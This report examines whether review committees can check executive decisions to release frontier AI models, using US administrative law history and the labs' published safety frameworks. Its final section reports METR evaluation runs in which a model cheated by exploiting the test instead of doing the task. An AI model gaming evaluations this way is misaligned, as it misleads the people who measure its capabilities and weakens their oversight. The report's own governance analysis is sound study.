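# Whether independent rule-applying bodies can check executive decisions on technology release

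## What it takes for a reviewer to check a release decision

Release review means testing a new technology against written conditions before its makers may put it into use. Aviation authorities do this for aircraft, medicines agencies for drugs, and some AI companies now do it for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Usually one person or office wants the release and somebody else examines it. The examiner may work for the same organisation and apply conditions that the organisation wrote. A few rules about powers, appointments and records determine whether such an examiner can stop a release or only comment on it.

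Suppose the chief of an AI company wants to release a new model on Thursday. The company's written rules require safeguards that keep users from getting serious help with cyberattacks, and they specify how testers will measure this. A review committee looks at the test results on Tuesday and finds that the model doesn't meet the requirement.

If the committee only advises, the chief can read its memo, weigh it against a rival's launch the same week, and release the model anyway. The memo gives her new information and perhaps something to explain later, but the decision is still hers. If the committee's refusal is binding, she has to fix the model, wait, or persuade the committee that its test was bad. But even a binding refusal won't stop her if she can rewrite the criterion that afternoon, because she can lower the standard until the model passes. The committee will have applied the new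 criterion honestly, no one will have broken a rule, and the file will show that the model met its criteria.

The chief is the executive here, the person or office that sets goals and wants the release decided a certain way. In a government, the executive might be a minister or a president. The committee is a reviewer, a person or body that tests a proposed release against stated criteria. An adjudicator is a reviewer that only decides single cases by applying rules to facts, as a judge does. When the chief chooses the criteria, she makes policy, a choice of goals or general rules that will govern many future cases. A ruling on Thursday's model is a case decision. If she sets aside the committee's result for that model alone, that is an override. A waiver is permission, from either the executive or the reviewer, to proceed with a model that does not meet a criterion. Overrides and waivers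 leave the failed criterion in view, but rewriting the criterion hides the failure, so the power to make policy matters a great deal even to people concerned with only one product.

OpenAI's published rules are close to the advisory version. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the test results, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse these decisions, and OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, said the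 board's Safety and Security Committee has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Directors who oversee the process can therefore issue a binding refusal, but the group that reviews the evidence on each model can only recommend one.

### Rules and cases in US administrative law

US law has dealt with a version of this problem since 1946, when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. The Department of Justice (1947) wrote in its manual on the Act that the whole statute is based on a distinction between rule making and adjudication, or between legislative and judicial functions. An agency makes a rule when it sets law or policy for the future, even if the rule applies to only one party, as when it fixes future rates for a single named utility. It adjudicates when it issues an order that disposes of a particular matter,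 typically by finding out what happened and what rights or liabilities follow. The procedures for the two differ sharply. In rule making, officials may consult anyone on the agency's staff, since the purpose is to form a policy. In formal adjudication, the Act requires a separation of functions, which keeps those who decide a case apart from those who investigated or prosecuted it.

Congress created administrative law judges, at first called hearing examiners, in the same Act to hear formal cases. The judge is an agency employee who holds a hearing much like a trial, finds the facts, applies the agency's regulations and writes a decision, on matters ranging from energy rates to disability benefits. The judge may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties can take part, and may not work under officials who investigate or prosecute. Under the United States Code's *Actions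 against administrative law judges* (2017), an agency may remove or suspend a judge only for good cause, which the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate federal body, must establish after giving the judge a chance to be heard. FALJC, an association of these judges, claims "complete decisional independence" for them, while the Congressional Research Service's *Removal Protections for Administrative Adjudicators* refers more cautiously to "some independence". The caution seems right, because the judge's decision is often not final. According to the Service's *Administrative Law Judges* (2010), the initial decision becomes the agency's decision only if no party appeals and the agency does not review the case on its own motion. An agency that reviews the case may reverse the decision.

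The Administrative Procedure Act gives only limited support to the idea that a good release reviewer should look like an administrative law judge. Permission to release a product closely resembles a licence, and the Act treats licensing as adjudication. But Congress exempted applications for initial licences from the separation of functions. The Department of Justice explained that a first application is often much like rule making, because the agency looks forward and weighs policy, and nobody is accused of anything. The separation applies when the agency wants to revoke or suspend an existing licence. Congress also exempted decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests, such as grading grain or refusing a pilot's certificate. The argument was that a hearing would add little, because the inspector's judgement would decide the matter anyway.

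A review of a new AI model resembles both exempt classes, because it is a first permission and much of the evidence comes from tests. Anyone who wants judge-like protections for the reviewer therefore cannot assume that licensing includes them, and has to write them in. The exemption for tests also makes the tester's independence important, since no later hearing will correct a tester who gave in to pressure. It is disputed whether anyone can separate policy from individual cases in the way the Act presupposes.

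### How a superior gets past a reviewer

None of the methods that follow requires the executive to show that the reviewer got the facts wrong.

If only "major releases" need review, an executive can avoid it by describing a new model as an update, a preview or an internal tool. OpenAI's framework partly prevents this. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, agentic systems that substantially extend the frontier even if only staff use them, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Where coverage is unclear, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage of a model's life, but it says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, so someone else can choose which decisions the group sees.

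An executive can get around a reviewer by changing the rule the reviewer applies. At OpenAI, an advisory group reviews proposed changes to the safety framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides. The same procedure applies to releases. The framework also allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

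OpenAI's 2026 model Astra shows why it is hard for outsiders to judge a rule change made while a case is pending. OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of any model that reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come near the threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold and that, given suitable tools and access, it could find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every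 stage.

The criteria were thus changing while the case they governed was still open. That alone does not show evasion. The old text lacked a Critical standard, so someone had to write one, and the new arrangements included monitoring that, by Constantin's account, adds about 20% in computing overhead. But a company that wanted to loosen its rules for one model could take the same steps. An outsider can distinguish the two cases only by comparing the old text with the new and reading the reasons for the change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, covers the company's obligations under California's frontier AI statute and the EU's code of practice. It commits OpenAI to submit material changes to that framework to the board committee for oversight and to publish its justification within 30 days of the update. A model could therefore ship under the new text before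 anyone outside the company has read why it changed.

An executive who cannot change a rule may still be able to replace the reviewer who applies it. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, and leadership appoints them, chooses the chair and decides who returns, so it can drop a stubborn member by letting the term expire. In the US government, an executive's power to replace a reviewer depends on removal protection, a rule that an official can be removed only for stated causes. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down that protection for the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court did not specify how far down an agency its reasoning applies. According to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026), the ambiguity may not matter much in practice, since a president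 can tell an agency head to remove a subordinate and can remove an agency head who refuses. The next test may involve adjudicators. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* described a case, due before a federal appeals court in the autumn of 2026, over the president's effort to fire two immigration judges.

The executive can also overrule the result, as agency heads do with the decisions of administrative law judges. *Political Review of Agency Adjudication and Recommendations for Reform* (Washington and Karukappadath, 2024) reports that many organisations and watchdogs object to political officials acting like appellate judges in disputes about their own policy. The objection is fair, but an open reversal, unlike the other methods, lets the person who lost know what happened and challenge the agency's final decision in federal court.

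The last way to weaken a reviewer is to leave it in place but withhold information or staff. A committee that relies on reports compiled by others knows only what they chose to include. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for deeper tests and outside expert opinion, which helps, but leadership controls the resources for the whole process. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders could not have settled the question by reading the company's published framework, because it gives the advisory group duties but does not guarantee it any staff.

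These methods can substitute for one another. If a company makes its committee's refusal binding and changes nothing else, its chief has a stronger motive to control the committee's membership or its rulebook.

### Five questions to ask of any reviewer

The questions below are this report's own test and have no legal standing. They apply to company committees, public agencies and bodies that have only been proposed in a bill.

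1. Must the decision come before the reviewer? A good answer names the events that trigger review and leaves doubtful cases to the reviewer.
2. Does a refusal bind? If someone can override it, the answer should name that person, since an override by a board differs from one by the executive who asked for the release.
3. Who can change the criteria, and can a change apply to a pending case? A rule that new criteria govern only later releases would stop the chief's rewrite on that afternoon. It would also stop an urgent tightening, so a designer might let stricter criteria apply at once and make looser ones wait.
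4. Who appoints, removes and funds the reviewers? Length of term belongs here, and so do staff and access to the test data.
5. Are overrides and reasons recorded where an outsider can contest them? OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasoning for major deployments and lets employees ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. Its list of public disclosures has no entry for a recommendation that leadership rejected.

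Strong answers to some of these questions do not make up for a weak answer to another. A reviewer with a binding refusal, secure tenure and a generous budget still cannot check a decision if the executive can keep the case away from it. The fifth question differs from the rest because a public record cannot block a decision. It can only make the other ways of avoiding review riskier for the executive, and for a purely advisory body that deterrent may be most of the influence it has.

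A check can fail by letting an executive release an unsafe product, the case considered so far, or by letting an executive block a safe one, whether to favour a competitor, to punish a company or out of excess caution. A US export-control order of June 2026 made the second failure a practical question for AI developers. A committee whose refusals bind the executive protects against an unsafe release, but its approvals must also be binding if it is to help an applicant whose product met every criterion and who still cannot get permission. Binding approvals hardly matter inside a company, since a firm that declines to sell its own product wrongs nobody in particular, but they matter a good deal when a government decides about someone else's product.

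Older US licensing law favoured applicants. The Department of Justice noted that under some statutes, including those for broadcasters and securities dealers, an agency could grant a licence without a hearing but had to offer one before refusing. Review procedures inside AI companies, by contrast, exist to catch releases that should not happen. Whoever designs a public body for AI releases has to decide how much of each protection to include, and has to ask the five questions separately for an executive who wants a release approved and for one who wants it refused.

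## Whether policy can be separated from decisions in single cases

The Administrative Procedure Act's separation of functions still leaves judges and prosecutors in one agency, under a head who also makes its policy. Between 1937 and 1963, several critics of US regulation proposed a fuller separation, with one body making policy and another deciding cases. Their opponents answered that nobody can decide cases under a general standard without making some policy. The dispute was about airline routes and television licences, but it applies directly to reviewers of new technology. If a ruling on a single product always involves a choice of policy, a committee that refuses a release is doing part of the executive's job, and the executive has a defensible reason to overrule it.

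### Three plans to divide the commissions

An independent regulatory commission is a US agency run jointly by several members, outside the departments that answer to the president. By the 1930s Congress had created more than a dozen. A typical commission wrote the rules for an industry, investigated breaches, prosecuted them and then judged them. In its 1937 report, the President's Committee on Administrative Management, which Franklin Roosevelt had asked to study the executive branch, called the commissions a headless "fourth branch" of government. It complained that they made policy without answering to the president, as policy-makers should. It also thought judges should be free of pressure, but commissioners heard cases while exposed to the lobbying that policy-makers properly receive, and they often judged charges they had brought themselves. The Committee wanted to move each commission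 into a department and split it into a judicial section, made up of the commissioners, and an administrative section, made up of their staff.

Louis Hector, a member of the Civil Aeronautics Board, proposed a similar plan. The Board was the five-member commission that decided which airlines could fly which routes. Time's *Personnel* (1959) reported that he resigned after two and a half years and sent President Eisenhower a long memorandum, which Lyon's *Murmurs in the Administrative State* (1960) summarised and quoted. Hector wrote that the Board had almost no general policies and went case by case, sometimes changing course apparently without knowing it. Some airlines had built their route cases on a policy that the Board had applied for three years, but the Board dropped it while their cases were under way. The staff who drafted the Board's opinions deliberately avoided statements of principle,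 because the next day they might have to justify the opposite result. Hector thought a separate court would end this. Separation, he wrote, "would in effect compel active policy-making", since judges outside the agency could not work from vague phrases that its staff had written to suit a result.

Newton Minow chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, from 1961 to 1963. *Equal Time* (Minow 1964) reprints the letter he sent President Kennedy as he left. He argued that seven commissioners who disagreed about policy would put off the question until a case arose and then decide cases inconsistently. Each commissioner also voted thousands of times a year, sometimes a hundred times in a week, so they had no time to judge cases properly and relied mostly on staff analysis and oral argument. Minow argued that a single administrator could not blame colleagues for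 the lack of a policy, and that judges who read the record and wrote their own opinions would need something definite to apply.

| Plan | Who would make policy | Who would decide cases |
|---|---|---|
| President's Committee on Administrative Management, 1937 | An administrative section of a department, under a career chief who answers to the department's secretary and through him to the president. It would also investigate and prepare the record. | A judicial section of the same department, whose members serve long, staggered terms and lose office only for stated causes. In high-volume work it would hear appeals on points of law. |
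| Hector, 1959 | The executive branch | An administrative court whose judges serve fixed terms. It would take major cases and appeals, and administrators would dispose of minor ones. |
| Minow, 1963 | A single administrator whom the president appoints, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss at will. The administrator would also investigate and enforce. | An administrative court modelled on the Tax Court |

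By Minow's account, Hector would also have given investigation and enforcement to a third body, such as the Department of Justice. Minow rejected that as too neat and likely to end in stalemate. He made one exception to his own plan, sending disputes about political broadcasts and fairness to the court instead of the administrator, presumably because a president's appointee should not decide which candidates get airtime. The American Bar Association proposed a similar plan for the Federal Trade Commission, and *Removal of Judicial Functions from Federal Trade Commission to a Trade Court* defends it against the Commission's chairman.

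A weakness of the 1937 plan was that the judicial section would decide cases on records and findings that the administrative section had selected and prepared. Judges with secure tenure would therefore see the evidence that the policy-makers' staff chose to send them. The Committee also considered it an advantage that the division of work between the two sections would be easy to change, but this could let an executive move a class of cases away from the independent judges without having to remove any of them.

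### Separation inside one agency

The 1937 report did not settle the matter. According to the Supreme Court's later account, which Justia reproduces, Roosevelt had the Attorney General name a committee of lawyers and jurists in 1939 to study administrative procedure. Its researchers studied 27 agencies in detail, and in 1941 the committee split. The majority agreed that mixing investigation or advocacy with judging was "plainly undesirable" (quoted in Lyon), but thought an agency could cure the problem "by appropriate internal division of labor". Three members dissented and wanted to put prosecuting and judging in separate, independent agencies.

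*Administrative Procedure*, Horack's review of the committee's report, describes the majority's plan to give each agency hearing commissioners with seven-year terms. The agency would nominate the commissioners, but a new Office of Federal Administrative Procedure would appoint them. Only that office could remove them, on formal charges such as fraud or neglect of duty. A commissioner's ruling would bind the agency unless its head took up the case for review. During that review, investigators and advocates could put their views to the agency head only in an open hearing, where the other side could answer them.

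The agency head's power of review kept policy under one person's control. If a commissioner filled a gap in the rules in a way the head disliked, the head could take up the case and fill it differently. But the power also covered findings of fact, so a head who wanted a particular applicant to lose could use it to bring that about. Congress accepted the same tradeoff for administrative law judges in 1946.

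Horack also doubted the design because the agency would pay the commissioner's salary while an outside office controlled his tenure, putting him under inconsistent pressures. The majority's long defence of the scheme seemed to him to reflect expediency more than conviction. He was no more confident about separate courts. There had already been apparent friction between the tax and customs bureaus and the specialised tribunals that heard their cases, though he acknowledged that these might be isolated incidents.

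The Department of Agriculture went further than the majority without creating a new body. *The Functions of the Judicial Officer, United States Department of Agriculture* (Flavin, 1958) describes an official who makes the final decision in place of the Secretary, without the Secretary's review, wherever a statute requires a hearing. But the Judicial Officer holds this power by delegation. A reorganisation in 1953 returned all such delegated powers to the Secretary, who then delegated the officer's powers to him again. The head of a company could likewise make a review committee's refusals binding by memo, and a later memo could undo this.

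### The argument that the two cannot be separated

Opinion among specialists ran against a full split. Robinson (1970), in *The Making of Administrative Policy*, wrote that the idea had won few supporters. He listed four opponents: Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, Kenneth Culp Davis, who wrote a leading treatise on administrative law, William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Carl Auerbach, a law professor who had written a reply to Hector. A fifth critic, Lee Loevinger, objected mainly to the cost and inefficiency. Charles Nutting, commenting in 1955 on an earlier plan for an administrative court, had asked the most searching question. Regulating and judging are so interrelated, he suggested, that taking the second away from an agency might damage the first. Hector, as Lyon pointed out, did not ask that question. The argument behind it has four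 steps:

1. General criteria leave gaps.
2. Someone has to fill a gap in order to decide the case in which it appears.
3. Filling the gap is a choice of policy.
4. A separate adjudicator therefore either makes policy without answering to anyone for it, or defers to the policy-maker and gives up its independence.

#### How large the gaps are

Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to award licences as the "public convenience, interest, or necessity" required. Friendly, quoted by Minow, compared this to asking the board of the Metropolitan Opera to decide, after a public hearing and with written reasons, whether the public interest called for Renata Tebaldi or a promising American soprano on opening night. The Commission developed criteria covering local ownership, broadcasting experience, proposed programmes, finances and other media holdings, but never settled how much each one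 counted. A local novice and an experienced owner of several stations could therefore both claim to satisfy the standard. Bernard Schwartz, former chief counsel to a House inquiry into the agencies, analysed some sixty contested television cases and concluded, as Lyon reports, that the Commission juggled its criteria to reach almost any result it wanted.

No court could have applied that standard without making policy judgments. But the same Commission had a rule limiting how many stations one owner could hold, which anyone could apply by counting the stations. A numerical pass mark on an AI safety test would leave similarly little room for policy judgment, provided people agree on how to run the test.

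A clear criterion can also stop being useful. In a speech after he left office, Minow described the enormous effort that went into choosing the best local owner for a television channel. By 1963 most stations carried network programmes through the evening, so viewers would see much the same thing whoever won. An adjudicator could have applied the local-ownership criterion correctly and made little difference to what viewers saw, and only someone with the power to make policy could replace the criterion.

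#### Whether a gap has to be filled during a case

An agency can fill many gaps in a statute by making rules before anyone applies. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956), the Federal Communications Commission had proposed new limits on station ownership. Storer already held the maximum when it applied for one more station. The Commission adopted the limits and dismissed the application at the same time, without a hearing. Storer argued that the statute promised a full hearing before any denial, but the Supreme Court disagreed. Robinson explains that the Court treated the power to make rules as a power to add conditions to the statute, so an application that broke a valid rule failed just as if it had broken the statute itself. The Court's one condition was that the Commission allow some flexibility for cases in which the public interest required an exception, which it had done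 by letting applicants ask for a waiver.

The Court extended this to another agency in *FPC v. Texaco* (1964). The Federal Power Commission had banned certain price-changing clauses from natural gas contracts and then rejected two producers' applications because their contracts contained such clauses. The Court held that the Commission could reject, without a hearing, applicants who neither meet the rule nor "show reasons why in the public interest the rule should be waived".

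These cases show that not every licensing decision has to reopen questions of policy. Policy still enters single cases through waivers, because whether the public interest justifies an exception for one applicant is a policy question. Agencies also have to take waiver requests seriously. Robinson cites a 1969 appeals court decision that reversed the Communications Commission for failing to do so. Any division between policy and cases therefore has to specify who grants waivers. If the executive does, a waiver works much like an override, and if the adjudicator does, the adjudicator makes a little policy each time. *Storer* and *Texaco* don't address that choice, because in each case a single commission both wrote the rule and applied it.

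*Storer* also involved a rule change while an application was pending, like the company chief's afternoon rewrite. But the Commission had announced its proposal long before Storer applied, and Storer had filed objections, whereas the chief's staff would get no such warning. Robinson mentions a harsher example from 1957, in which an appeals court let the Securities and Exchange Commission remove a company from a stock exchange because the company's condition from 1953 to 1955 fell short of standards the exchange adopted in 1955.

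An agency sometimes discovers a gap in its rules only when it has to decide a case. *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) concerned the managers of a utility holding company, who bought its preferred stock while the company was reorganising under the Commission's supervision. No rule forbade this, but the Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other holders, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The majority wrote that an agency should make policy by rule where it can, but may need to decide case by case when it did not foresee a problem, knows too little to commit itself to a rule, or faces a problem too varied for any rule to capture. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that the Commission had penalised the managers although no law had prohibited what they did.

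The majority's reasons are good, and they apply with some force to a technology that changes every few months. Still, an adjudicator that finds a gap in the policy doesn't have to fill it. It can send the question back to the policy-maker and wait for an answer, or it can apply a default, for instance that a release stays blocked until someone writes the missing criterion. Both options can cause delay, which was already severe at the Communications Commission. Minow found one case still pending in 1963 that had begun while he was a soldier in India in the Second World War. A default of refusal would also let an executive that wants to block a product do so by leaving a criterion unwritten.

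#### Whether filling a gap is a choice of policy

Suppose a release criterion requires "effective" safeguards against misuse. The testers and the developer may disagree about how many attacks got through, which is a question of fact. They may disagree about whether "effective" covers attacks that take an expert several days, which is a question about what the text means. Or they may agree on both points but disagree about whether the model's benefits justify accepting a small remaining risk. That last question is plainly one of policy, because answering it means ranking one goal against another.

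The President's Committee noticed the difficulty in 1937. It wrote that most of the commissions' work consisted of applying legislative standards to concrete cases, a function "at once discretionary and judicial", which required both responsibility to the president and independence from him. Yet it also called the division of work between its two sections "relatively simple". These statements are hard to reconcile. An independent body can determine the number of attacks with little loss, and the executive can rank the goals, but both have a claim to decide what an unclear word means.

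#### Who wins when the two bodies disagree

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Secretary of Labor writes and enforces workplace safety standards, and a separate three-member Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission decides the cases that employers contest. The two bodies' disagreement over the meaning of a standard reached the Supreme Court in *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991). The Secretary had cited a steel company for giving 28 workers respirators that failed a fit test. The Commission threw out the citation because it read the regulation that the Secretary had relied on as a duty to train workers in using respirators, and found the duty to ensure a proper fit in a different regulation. An appeals court deferred to the Commission's reading.

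The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that where a regulation is ambiguous and both readings are reasonable, courts should follow the Secretary's. The Court reasoned that the Secretary had written the standards and so was better placed to know their purpose, and that the Secretary's department dealt with many more workplaces than the Commission, which saw only contested cases. It also doubted that Congress had meant to make two bodies responsible for the policy of one statute. It concluded that Congress had given the Commission the powers of a court reviewing an agency: to find the facts, apply the standards to them, and reject the Secretary's reading if the text could not support it or it was otherwise unreasonable.

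This ruling strongly supports the argument that policy cannot be separated from decisions in single cases. The Commission was a separate adjudicator whose members had fixed terms, yet the Court deferred to the Secretary on the meaning of ambiguous rules because it treated interpretation as part of making policy. The Commission still kept the power to find facts, which decide many cases, and the Court made allowance for employers that had no fair notice of the Secretary's interpretation. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) later limited this kind of deference to rules that remain genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried all the ordinary tools of interpretation.

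Control over a release committee's criteria includes control over what they mean. A company might promise never to rewrite a criterion during a review but still let its chief issue binding interpretations at any time. The committee would then be independent only in judging test results. The third of the five questions, about who can change the criteria, therefore has to cover interpretations too.

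Minow recognized that the court might make policy, and he called this the one objection to his plan with some validity. He answered that the court could fill a gap whenever the administrator had failed to set a policy or had preferred to wait for the facts of a hearing, and that the administrator could write a clearer rule if he disliked the result. This seems to weaken the last step of the argument, because the adjudicator doesn't have to choose between deferring and making policy unaccountably. It makes a provisional choice and gives reasons, and the accountable official can replace the policy for the future while leaving the decided case alone. Meta's Oversight Board works similarly, in that its rulings on single posts bind the company but its policy recommendations do not.

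Minow's answer, which is to leave decided cases alone, suits some kinds of case better than others. An employer who wins against a citation keeps that win even if the Secretary later changes the rule. But if the executive changes the criterion after a model fails, the developer can submit the same model again the next week, and the executive will have reversed the refusal while formally respecting it. Leaving decided cases alone protects a refusal only if an unchanged product also counts as the same case for some fixed period.

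### Friendly's remedy and Hector's complaint

Friendly agreed with much of the diagnosis, and Minow cites him for the view that the agencies had been markedly deficient in making policy. In his 1962 Harvard lectures, *The Federal Administrative Agencies: The Need for Better Definition of Standards*, Friendly proposed that the agencies keep their cases but define the standards by which they decided them. *Administrative Law and the Legacy of Henry J. Friendly* (Randolph, 1999) quotes his similar advice that judges should look for a principle that fits everyone with a similar problem and abandon it openly if it fails.

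Friendly also saw a limit to this approach. He thought rational standards might be impossible in comparative licensing, and that auctioning the channel to the highest bidder might be better. An auction takes the judgement away from everyone, including the independent adjudicator. The Communications Commission adopted procedures for auctioning broadcast licences in 1998, some 36 years later. Auctions work for a channel that several competent firms want, but they have no obvious counterpart where the question is whether a product is safe, since willingness to pay is not evidence of safety.

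Better standards would have met Hector's most concrete complaint, that an airline could find the rules changed halfway through its case. The airline could have read the policy and trusted the Board to announce changes. But Hector also thought standards were missing because an agency that decides its own cases can settle each one without stating its policy, and stays vague to keep its freedom. Friendly's remedy does less to address this, since it relies on agencies to define the standards they have avoided defining. Robinson's account of the years after *Storer* lends Hector's theory some support. The Court had shown the agencies in 1956 how much they could settle by rule, but most of them were slow to use the power. Robinson considered several legal explanations and found it more plausible that the agencies didn't want to engage in broad policy planning.

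Hector's mechanism also has little evidence behind it. Congress never split the Civil Aeronautics Board or the Communications Commission along these lines, so nobody found out whether a separate court would have forced them to set clear policies. A court given only the phrase "public convenience, interest, or necessity" as guidance might also have decided cases inconsistently. Lyon suggested that Hector blamed the agencies too much and Congress too little, since Congress had set them up with only vague declarations of policy.

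Even excellent standards would not resolve several of Hector's other complaints. Commissioners would still meet privately with companies whose cases they were about to judge, and vote on summaries of records they had not mastered. Separate agencies would still pursue conflicting policies, as when the Civil Aeronautics Board exempted airlines from the antitrust laws that two other agencies were enforcing. Landis (1960) told Kennedy in *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect* that coordination of policy was "sadly lacking" in transport, communications and energy.

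Friendly and Hector disagreed less than their places in the debate suggest, because both plans need good criteria first. If an agency writes precise standards, an outside court can apply them, and the main objection to Hector's court is much weaker. But splitting the agency when nobody can write such standards only moves the arbitrary choice to another body. Hector can still argue that a split gives someone a reason to write them.

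### Impossible, or a matter of degree

People who say that policy and cases are inseparable may mean that every decision in a single case is a policy choice, so no adjudicator can be meaningfully independent of the policy-maker. Or they may mean that some are policy choices, and that the proportion depends on how precise the criteria are and how well people understand the subject.

The ownership rule in *Storer* defeats the first claim. An official who counts an applicant's stations and compares the total with a limit makes no policy, although whoever set the limit did. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission is further evidence against the claim, since it has decided contested cases for half a century under standards it doesn't write. Nearly everything else supports the second claim: the 1937 committee's admission about applying standards, the reasons in *Chenery*, Minow's concession,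 and the persistence of waivers after *Storer* and *Texaco*. The second claim is also compatible with a separate adjudicator, as long as somebody has decided what happens when the rules leave a gap.

Policy is harder to separate from decisions in single cases when the technology is new. The *Chenery* majority's conditions for making policy through cases were an unforeseen problem, little experience and great variety. These describe the first review of an unfamiliar kind of AI model better than the review of the latest version of an old airliner. A release committee will therefore find more gaps in its rules than the Tax Court does, and an executive will more often be right to say that a ruling against a release contains a policy choice. If the committee's written reasons separate what it measured from what it had to decide for itself, the executive can fairly take over the second part, but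 not a measured failure under a clear criterion.

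## Writing release criteria that a reviewer can apply

A release committee can hold an executive to a measured failure only if the criterion tells it what to measure. Lawyers distinguish two ways of writing a criterion. A rule depends on a number or a listed fact, while a standard depends on a judgement. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. (When Friendly wanted agencies to define better standards, he meant stated criteria of either kind.)

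Numerical rules sometimes give wrong results because the number only roughly tracks what the rule is meant to control. A speed limit of 30 penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road but allows another to drive at 30 in fog. A requirement that a model refuse 99% of the harmful requests in a named test will block some harmless models and pass some dangerous ones, especially once developers train their models on similar requests. A standard such as "acceptable risk" lets the reviewer consider circumstances that the number leaves out. A wise and well-informed reviewer would make fewer mistakes with such a standard than with a numerical rule, but a hurried or frightened one might make more, and those mistakes would be hard to prove because honest people disagree about what is acceptable.

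A reviewer applying a rule decides only whether a specified fact is present. A standard such as "acceptable risk" also requires the reviewer to decide how much risk to accept. This gives the reviewer more discretion, but it makes the reviewer's refusals easier to set aside because that decision is partly a matter of policy.

### Rules and standards in the labs' frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mostly on standards. It defines capability levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Google may release a model that has reached such a level after safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". In assessing that risk, Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, past incidents, and whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker protection. Google concedes that its assessments "will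 often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a developer to make "a strong argument", for example that small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing a model. Anthropic addresses these criteria to the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and requires sufficient safeguards for a model at that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, argues that the company specified too little about the level of assurance for the requirement to be much of a commitment.

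The frameworks also contain some rules. Anthropic and Google both have a threshold for AI that can replace their own researchers at a reasonable cost. Anthropic's limit is "within a factor of 5" of competitive costs, and Google's is "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". If an AI system could do all the work for three times what the staff cost, Anthropic's threshold would cover it, while Google could argue either way. OpenAI handles persuasion "outside the Preparedness Framework". This exclusion is also a rule, since a reviewer can apply it by checking the category, but it means that no model can fail the framework for being too persuasive.

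An exception can turn a rule back into a standard. Google recommends a specific level of security against theft for each dangerous capability, using a scale based on one from RAND, a research institute. But a model without that level can still qualify if, in Google's words, "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". So a reviewer could find that the recommended measures were missing and still have no ground for refusal.

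Many of the firm numbers in Anthropic's policy govern procedure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees. Anyone with the publication dates and the distribution list can check this. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year, which covers procedural compliance but not "substantive outcomes".

Anthropic used to set more of its requirements in advance. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a first version that defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's (2026) page of policy updates includes a 2024 list of the requirements it missed in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it thought the extra days improved them. Its policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer between tests, which it couldn't estimate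 with confidence using its techniques. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies. It now calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

Rules do have these drawbacks, but Anthropic could report being three days late only because its policy contained a deadline. A requirement to make a strong argument gives a reviewer no comparable way to measure a breach. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi made a related criticism of the company's 2026 rewrite, arguing that because the criteria are flexible and Anthropic can change them at any time, "the central principle is trust".

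### When the scoring decides the case

A number does not make a criterion a rule unless people also agree on how to produce the number. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They differ in how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, that is, exploited the test instead of doing the task. Suppose a company had set a ceiling of 40 hours for release:

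| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | Result under a 40-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | Pass |
| Not at all, because METR discards the run | About 71 hours | Fail |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Fail |

The model and the ceiling are the same in every row, so the result depends on the scoring convention. If the criterion doesn't specify a convention, whoever chooses one after the test decides the result.

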